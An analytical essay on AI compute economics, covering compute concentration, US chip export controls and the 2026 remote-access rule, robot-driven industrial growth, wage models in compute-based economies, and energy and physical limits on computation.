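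He also expects AI companies to use a shrinking share of their compute to serve customers. Suppose a company with 20 gigawatts moves a tenth of it from customers to research. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the company gives up $200 billion in annual revenue. Shareholders might well object, but he thinks the boards would accept the loss because they expect more advanced AI to be worth far more. If he is right, demand for compute could keep rising even after the companies have enough chips for all their customers.

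### When two companies hold most of the supply

A company can grow faster than the industry only by increasing its share, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and triple their stock every year, while the world's stock doubles:

| Year | World stock | The two companies' stock | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
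| 2 | 400 | 180 | 45% |
| 3 | 800 | 540 | 68% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,620 | impossible |

By the fourth year the two companies would need more compute than exists. Even if they took all of it, their combined stock could then only double each year. Either company could grow faster only by taking compute from the other.

Epoch AI makes a similar calculation, assuming that capacity grows fourfold a year for the two companies and threefold for the world. Their share then rises from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years, and to 80% in about five. World capacity has more recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, their share would reach 40% after 1.6 years and 80% after 3.2.

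Dylan Patel's forecast reaches the limit sooner. He discusses a scenario in which the two companies reach 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, taking 70% to 80% of that year's new capacity. If they have 12 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and take 45% of the 50 gigawatts he expects to be added in 2027, they will enter 2028 with 34.5 gigawatts. They would then need 94% of the 70 gigawatts he expects to be added in 2028 to reach 100. If they took 70% to 80%, they would have 84 to 91 gigawatts, which is still over two-fifths of his world total. That would be more than half of the world's computing power if newer chips do enough extra work per watt.

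After that, the companies' compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's did too. Epoch AI says computation per dollar has been rising about 30% a year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually. If it starts at $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $9 trillion in 2029, more than a quarter of current American GDP. Epoch considers that possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the companies' compute has to grow more slowly, although they could still improve their models, since even constant spending adds chips every year.

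### The 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but for years they could legally rent them. In an early example from CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, the speech-recognition company iFlytek couldn't buy Nvidia's A100 but could rent it through a cloud provider. The American government had treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

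The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around the limits on physical sales. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone in the world supplying advanced chips covered by the controls needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

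"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For an H100, the calculation is:

- 1,979 trillion operations a second × 8 bits per operation ≈ 15,800 units per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That many H100s draw about 1.1 megawatts. About 300 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, or four racks, would also reach the limit. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese AI companies have 100 to 200 megawatts each, and ByteDance considerably more. The rule therefore covers any data center large enough to matter for training their main models.

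Sites that share work over a network count as one site, but a Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. Those chips would be of little use for training a large model but might be enough to serve users, since copies of a small model can run separately.

Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Suppliers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies are exempt from this requirement if BIS receives monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

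The rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who say the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The company's forecast is for the worst case, and some of its suppliers may get licenses.

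Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already late with its next large model, GLM-5.5, before the new rule took effect. One of the sources blamed this partly on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The rule could push the release into 2027.

Distillation also helps explain how Chinese companies stayed fairly close to Anthropic with perhaps a twenty-fifth to a fiftieth of its compute. By training on American models' answers, they benefited from compute that American companies had paid for. If distillation and renting compute both become much harder, Chinese companies' own share of compute will matter more.

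### Earlier controls and China's own chips

The United States had been tightening its controls since 2022, with one notable exception:

- **October 2022:** New rules stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes.
- **November 2023:** BIS began requiring licenses for chips sold to Chinese-owned companies outside China. In May 2026 it confirmed that this still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.
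- **December 2024:** BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. It also added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.
- **January 2026:** BIS relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse a license with a decision on each application.

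The early rules had weaknesses. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the rules limited how fast chips could exchange data, and manufacturers could avoid this limit by selling chips with adjustable speeds. Developers could also use large numbers of weaker chips, though this took more electricity and effort. In 2023, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone, although the controls aimed to keep China from making logic chips that advanced.

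Even so, China's share of new AI compute fell sharply. Dylan Patel estimates that in 2022 China added 30% to 35% of the world's new compute and the United States 45% to 50%. By 2026, the United States was adding about 70% of new capacity, measured in gigawatts, and China less than 10%. He attributes some of the change to American investors' greater willingness to fund startups, so the controls don't account for all of it.

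He says that in 2026 China still relied mostly on smuggled chips, high-bandwidth memory from Samsung, and dies that TSMC had made without realizing the buyers were acting for Huawei. He expects SMIC and the memory maker CXMT to raise production in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese-made chips could add 5 to 10 gigawatts in a year. China would then have at most 30 gigawatts of AI compute in total.

For 2029, he considers another 50 gigawatts reasonable, though some of that could come from foreign chips. Fifty gigawatts of Chinese chips would do as much work as 20 gigawatts of American ones. The 2029 figure looks optimistic because domestic production would have to grow at least fivefold in a year unless imports made up much of the difference. Fabs take years to build, and he doesn't expect China to make many EUV machines by 2030.

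Even under that forecast, China would be far behind. If each Chinese gigawatt is worth 0.4 American ones, China's 80 gigawatts at the end of 2029 would equal 32 American gigawatts. OpenAI or Anthropic alone could have more than that by the end of 2028.

### The case for and against the controls

IAPS argues that compute is a strategic resource like oil. It is scarce and valuable, and a few companies in countries friendly to the United States control the hardest steps in making it. IAPS notes that oil gave the Allies a major advantage in the Second World War, after the United States embargoed Japan in 1941. But the embargo also helped bring on the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later, which shows that cutting off a vital resource can provoke the country that needs it.

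The more specific argument for the controls is that if AI soon begins to automate AI research, the country with more compute at that point could gain a lead that is hard to close. The controls would then have been worthwhile even if China made plenty of chips a few years later. Dwarkesh Patel, who had been unsure about the controls, thought they would count as a notable success if Dylan Patel's figures for China proved right.

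The case weakens if progress is slower. Dylan Patel says China subsidizes its chip industry more than all other countries combined subsidize theirs, and he expects it to catch up given enough time. The controls also give Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from domestic manufacturers, which helps those manufacturers improve.

John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, whom IAPS quotes, adds that a shortage of chips has pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and that once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both. IAPS answers that if less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and new methods would come mostly from universities, which have few chips. This is a good reply to the idea that scarcity helps overall, but Villasenor could still be right about the longer term.

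When BIS relaxed the H200 rules, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a statement that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Chinese customers who build their software around Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's. But many members of Congress think the controls are too weak, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licenses for chip sales to China.

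The export controls have very probably reduced the compute available to Chinese developers, but they haven't so far prevented them from producing good models. How much the controls slow China from here depends largely on how many licenses BIS grants for H200 sales in China and for data centers abroad.

### Whether more supply would end the competition

More supply would do more to satisfy ordinary customers, who need enough compute for a particular job, than to satisfy two companies trying to outdo each other. In the earlier example, the rivals keep doubling until each has four gigawatts. They stop there because going to eight would cost another $40 billion and bring in only $25 billion in sales.

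Now suppose new factories cut the rent in half, to $5 billion per gigawatt. Going from four gigawatts to eight costs only another $20 billion, so both companies double again. Each now spends the same $40 billion as before on twice the compute, but neither has gained on the other or is any more satisfied with its share.

The competition for chips would ease if extra compute stopped producing noticeably better models, or if customers stopped paying more for the best model. Companies would then buy only the chips they needed to serve their users. Chinese developers' success with much less compute suggests this could happen, although their use of distillation weakens that evidence.

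A larger supply of Nvidia chips elsewhere can't end the shortage Chinese developers face, because the American government decides whether they may use those chips. In late November, The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. That makes chips easier to rent for everyone except the Chinese companies that had been using them. Those companies will need licenses or enough chips made in China.

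## Robot-built factories and economies that run on compute

Rival AI companies keep bidding against each other partly because the supply of chips can't catch up with demand. People have to polish the mirrors for chipmaking machines, build the fabs and wire the data centers, and training more workers takes years. If robots could do this work and build more robots, the supply of chips would no longer depend on the number of skilled workers. Researchers call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". The world's factories might then double their output every year or two, and perhaps eventually much faster.

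### How robots would build more robots

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three stages. In the first, AI directs people who do the physical work. In the second, robots and automated factories make copies of themselves without human labor. In the third, machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case that output could double every week, far faster than today's factories could manage.

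The second stage is easier to estimate because it could use machines that already exist. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes only that AI can do people's mental work at a competitive price, and argues that such an AI could also control a robot. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labor worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. This leaves out the cost of the robot's computing, but even a whole H100 at $3 an hour would add only about five days.

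Replacing workers with robots could let an economy grow much faster. Suppose an economy has $100 worth of machines. Each year they produce $115 worth of goods, and $20 worth of the machines wear out. If people consume four-fifths of the output, $23 is left. Replacing the worn-out machines takes $20 of that, so the stock grows by 3%. If the economy instead turned all its output into machines, the stock would grow by $95 and nearly double in a year. Today there wouldn't be enough workers to run the extra machines, but robots could run them.

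Binder does this calculation with real data, using tables in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Binder's results depend on what the economy does with its output:

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Economy reinvests everything | About 1 year |
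| Same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Economy reinvests half | 20 months |
| Economy stops burning fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

These times apply to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's factories, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Data centers might therefore become more expensive at the start of an industrial explosion.

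### Materials, experience and chips for the robots

The robot industry is still very small. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production doubles about every three years, averaged over all kinds of robots. A shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, caps humanoid robots at roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that around 17,000 are now made each year. Reaching 10 million a year would take about nine doublings, or 28 years at the average rate. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI matching human workers, which would require a doubling about every five months.

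Materials could also run short. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* reports that a very large AI data center can need up to 50,000 tons of copper and that a new copper mine takes 15 to 20 years to open. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. This is a good answer about cost, but it doesn't address the delay. In an economy that doubles every year, demand would grow more than 30,000-fold in the 15 years it takes to open a mine. Robots would have to open mines much faster, or engineers would have to find substitutes for copper.

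For output to double ever faster, manufacturers also have to learn by doing. In many industries, each doubling of the total number of units made cuts the cost of the next unit by a roughly constant percentage. Suppose the first doubling of robot output takes a year, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years instead of ten years. If this pattern continued without limit, output would double infinitely many times within five years.

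Real factories can't grow this way. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such growth is possible only if the time to complete each loop falls rapidly toward zero. A robot factory still takes time to build, however clever its designers are, and a wafer still has to go through hundreds of steps. A smarter AI might learn more from each unit it makes, but that would bring the savings forward once rather than shorten every later doubling.

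Experience is especially important in chipmaking. ASML needed years to get from working EUV machines to mass production, and even Musk's Terafab would depend on those machines. Input-output tables record how much an industry spends on equipment, but not how long it takes to learn skills such as polishing an EUV machine's mirrors. An automated economy might therefore double its output of steel and solar panels several times before doubling its output of advanced chips.

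Binder argues that production can keep growing even while AI can't do some of the work. If people still have to handle one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. At one doubling a year, AI would have more than four years to learn the remaining task. But the workers have to learn it first, and a laid-off driver can't quickly learn a Zeiss optician's job.

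The robots would also need chips. If each one used an H100-equivalent, 34 million robots would use all the AI chips operating in late 2026. Many robots could probably run on much less. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't change the growth rate much, but builders would still be limited by how many chips had been made. So the explosion would probably make compute scarcer until the robots had built new fabs.

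### Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on compute

Suppose the robots do build the fabs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what compute and human labor would then be worth. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. His model has two premises: AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and the total amount of compute keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work:

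X = L + Q/α

- X is the amount of work done.
- L is the human labor that goes into it.
- Q is the compute that goes into it.
- α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labor.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work can stay fixed without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo's examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics.

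AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. If one bottleneck task were done only by people, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew. That would limit growth, just as a fixed stock of chips limits AI research when labor grows. The price of the task would rise until it was worth using chips to do it.

After that, output becomes linear in compute, which means that each extra chip adds the same amount. Take an economy of 100 workers in which each unit of output requires an hour of engineering and an hour of farming. Without AI, 50 people do each job and produce 50 units an hour. Now suppose AI can do an hour of engineering with two chips and an hour of farming with one. A unit of output then takes three chips. All 100 people should become engineers, because each of them saves two chips there and would save only one on a farm. Together they are worth 200 chips, so:

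output per hour = (number of chips + 200) ÷ 3

| Chips | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 300 | 167 | 67 | 40% |
| 3,000 | 1,067 | 67 | 6% |
| 30,000 | 10,067 | 67 | 0.7% |

Each worker earns as much as two chips, or two-thirds of a unit an hour. That is more than the half unit they earned before AI, but the wage never rises again, no matter how many chips the economy adds. Almost all the new income goes to the chips' owners.

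### Wages and the rent of a chip

Suppose one H100 running all year could do one person's job. At a rent of $2 an hour for 8,760 hours, the chip would cost about $17,500 a year, and an employer who had to pay a person more than that would rent the chip instead. At $20 an hour, the chip would cost about $175,000, so people could earn up to ten times as much before employers switched to chips. At the late-November 2026 rent of almost $3 an hour, the limit on pay would be about $26,000.

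This limit also applies to people in supplementary jobs. A hotel may keep its human staff for decades, but only because they cost less than the compute that would replace them. If their wages rose above that cost, the hotel would automate.

Cheap compute therefore threatens wages in a way that scarce compute doesn't. But workers also buy what the chips produce, so a lower wage in dollars could still buy more. Restrepo shows that total wages, measured in goods, never fall below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. A farm in the AI-free zone would also need land and electricity, and data centers might outbid it for them.

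A shortage of compute would also make wages change more gradually, because employers could automate each job only as enough chips became available. If chips are already plentiful when AI becomes able to do a job, every employer can automate it at once, and wages can drop suddenly.

The model doesn't show that compute will stay valuable, because its assumptions guarantee that result. Restrepo calls the second premise "Abundant Compute", but the model assumes that output grows in proportion to its inputs and that nothing else is scarce, so every chip always has a use and a price. If the economy also needed land, and output grew with the square root of the number of chips, four times as many chips would only double output, and each chip would be worth half as much. With enough chips, the value of one more would approach zero.

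Compute could instead become more expensive even as it becomes more plentiful. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes every chip more productive, so the value of a chip, measured in goods, keeps rising.

### How much computing the world's energy could support

Compute can't grow without limit, because every calculation uses energy. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates how much computation different shares of the world's energy could support. The world uses about 20 trillion watts of energy in all forms, including fuel for transport and heating. Sharma assumes that hardware does 10¹² FLOP per joule after accounting for cooling and idle time. The last column of the table assumes hardware 200 times as efficient.

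| Share of world energy | FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | With better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (200 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²³ | 100 million | 20 billion |
| 5% | 10²⁴ | 500 million | 100 billion |
| 10% | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1 billion | 200 billion |

AI data centers used about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026), or 0.15% of the total. Dylan Patel's forecast would bring their share to about 1% by the end of 2028.

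Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine thinking. That is too optimistic for present hardware, since 1% of the world's energy would power one H100-equivalent for every 80 people, but it becomes reasonable if chips improve. If hardware were 100 times as efficient, 5% of the world's energy would give each person as much computation as a human brain performs, using Sharma's estimate for the brain, which is ten times Carlsmith's. At the recent improvement rate of 40% a year, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take about 14 years.

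Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, count tokens instead. If American AI data centers use 326 terawatt-hours in 2028, the top of the range the paper cites, and efficiency doesn't improve, they could generate 225,000 tokens a day for every person on earth. Litowitz and colleagues compare this to a novel a day. An AI agent that generates 100 tokens a second would use up one person's daily share in 38 minutes.

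### How much better chips can get

An ordinary chip uses energy to switch its transistors and to charge the wires between them. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far engineers can reduce both without changing the basic technology. Its median estimate of the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach the median limit about 16 years after the H100, around 2038.

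A different kind of chip could perform even more operations per joule. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that one 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. At that limit, a joule could be enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 3 million times as many as the chips of early 2025 performed. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that limit.

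They also estimate that the world could supply chips with 300,000 times as much power as today, because AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold and solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times today's energy. They put AI's share at 0.1% to 0.3%, but Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts it at about 0.5% for 2025, so some of that hundredfold growth has already happened. The 3,000-fold increase would require covering much of the planet with solar panels, so people would presumably stop well short of it.

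Even these limits are only decades away at current growth rates. If total compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would use up all that power in about 19 years with conventional chips, or about 29 years with chips at Landauer's limit. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would allow another billionfold increase, enough for 22 more years of growth. Growth will have to slow long before then, and if demand is still growing when it does, compute will become scarcer.

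Conventional chips use energy to make their circuits give the same answer every time, keep to a central clock, pass signals in one direction and ignore their own past states. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that drop some of these requirements and let a circuit's natural behavior do part of the calculation. For example, current in a network of resistors settles into the pattern that loses the least energy as heat. An engineer can arrange the resistors so that this pattern represents the solution to an optimization problem.

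Several of the paper's authors work for Normal Computing, which is developing such chips, and the results so far come from small prototypes. One machine solved one kind of optimization problem over 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors, but these prototypes often lose their advantage on larger problems because moving data on and off the chip takes too long. Another used a tenth to a hundredth of the energy ordinary processors use. Neither comparison was with the best AI chips. Aifer and colleagues suggest that networks of self-adjusting resistors could eventually be a million times more efficient, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a language model.

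A special chip also helps only with the part of a job it can do. If it handles 90% of the work and uses no energy, a conventional chip still has to do the other 10%, so total energy use can't fall more than tenfold. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of owning an H100. A more efficient chip would help a company that can't get enough power, but it wouldn't reduce the cost of computing much unless it were also cheaper to build.

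### When compute would be cheap

The lowest price at which anyone would keep running a chip is roughly the cost of its electricity. For an H100 that is about 14 cents an hour, or a twentieth of the late-November rent. With chips 200 times as efficient, the electricity for the same computation would cost about $6 a *year*. The price could get close to this level, plus the cost of raw materials, only if four things were true:

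- Robots or better methods made fabs, chips and data centers very cheap to build.
- Several companies could make every essential part, so that no supplier could charge a large markup.
- Supply caught up with demand.
- Investors had no much better use for their money.

An industrial explosion would help with the first condition but work against the last. If $1,000 of machinery can become $2,000 in a year, nobody will put $1,000 into a chip that earns less. The chip would have to bring in at least $1,000 a year, or about 11 cents an hour, on top of its electricity. The price of compute could therefore approach the cost of energy and materials only after growth had slowed.

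Compute could become cheap by past standards much sooner. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which gives more weight to widely sold chips, finds that a dollar bought about 49% more computation each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the purchase price of a given amount of computing power would fall by 90% in about six years, even without robot-built factories. Rental prices rose during 2026, so users may wait longer to benefit, but a large fall over a decade or two is likely unless chip technology stalls.

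### When nobody would have to compete for it

People would not compete for compute if everyone had as much as they could use. In *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation*, Rosenbauer (2026) argues that ordinary computer users already do. A laptop that costs less than $1,000 may do trillions of calculations a second, yet its owner uses it to write documents that a computer from thirty years ago could have handled. Rosenbauer, who founded a computing company, expects people to run out of ideas for using compute before they run out of ways to make it.

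Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems with stable goals and personalities. Shiller thinks there could be billions of them by 2050, and expects their number to depend more on demand than on the supply of compute. The size of the human population partly determines how many AI friends and personal secretaries there are, but not how many AI office workers or simulated people. Shiller adds that if compute becomes plentiful enough, people may run large numbers of AIs that each contribute very little.

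Suppose demand did have a limit, and each of 10 billion people wanted 100 AI assistants working day and night, each running on one H100-equivalent. They would need a trillion H100-equivalents, about 30,000 times the number operating in late 2026. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the industry would reach that number in 11 years. If chips reached Ho and colleagues' median limit on energy efficiency, the assistants would use more than a third of the energy the world uses now. So it might be physically possible to satisfy even very large personal demands within a few decades, though probably not in 11 years.

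Demand may not have such a limit. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and AI would have to plan and run that production. Research could also use almost any amount of compute as long as it kept producing useful discoveries. If Rosenbauer is right and people run out of uses for compute, nobody will pay for the next generation of fabs, which he expects to cost trillions of dollars. Existing chips would then be plentiful until they wore out.

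Rival companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to satisfy, and so are rival countries. If economies double every year, a country two years ahead of its rival produces four times as much, including weapons. Binder therefore expects countries and companies to put most of their output into further growth. The competition could continue beyond Earth, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the problems advanced AI may cause.

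Rivals would stop outbidding each other for compute if having more gave them no advantage, but so far it has given them one. They could also agree to limit their compute, as countries have limited some weapons. Binder doubts that a ban on automated industry would last, because any country that broke it would become vastly richer within a few years. A limit on advanced chips would be easier to enforce while only one company makes EUV machines, but not if robots could build those machines anywhere.

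The contest could also end with one side winning. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Such a country might then have all the compute it wanted, but everyone else would need its permission to use any, much as Chinese developers now depend on American licenses.
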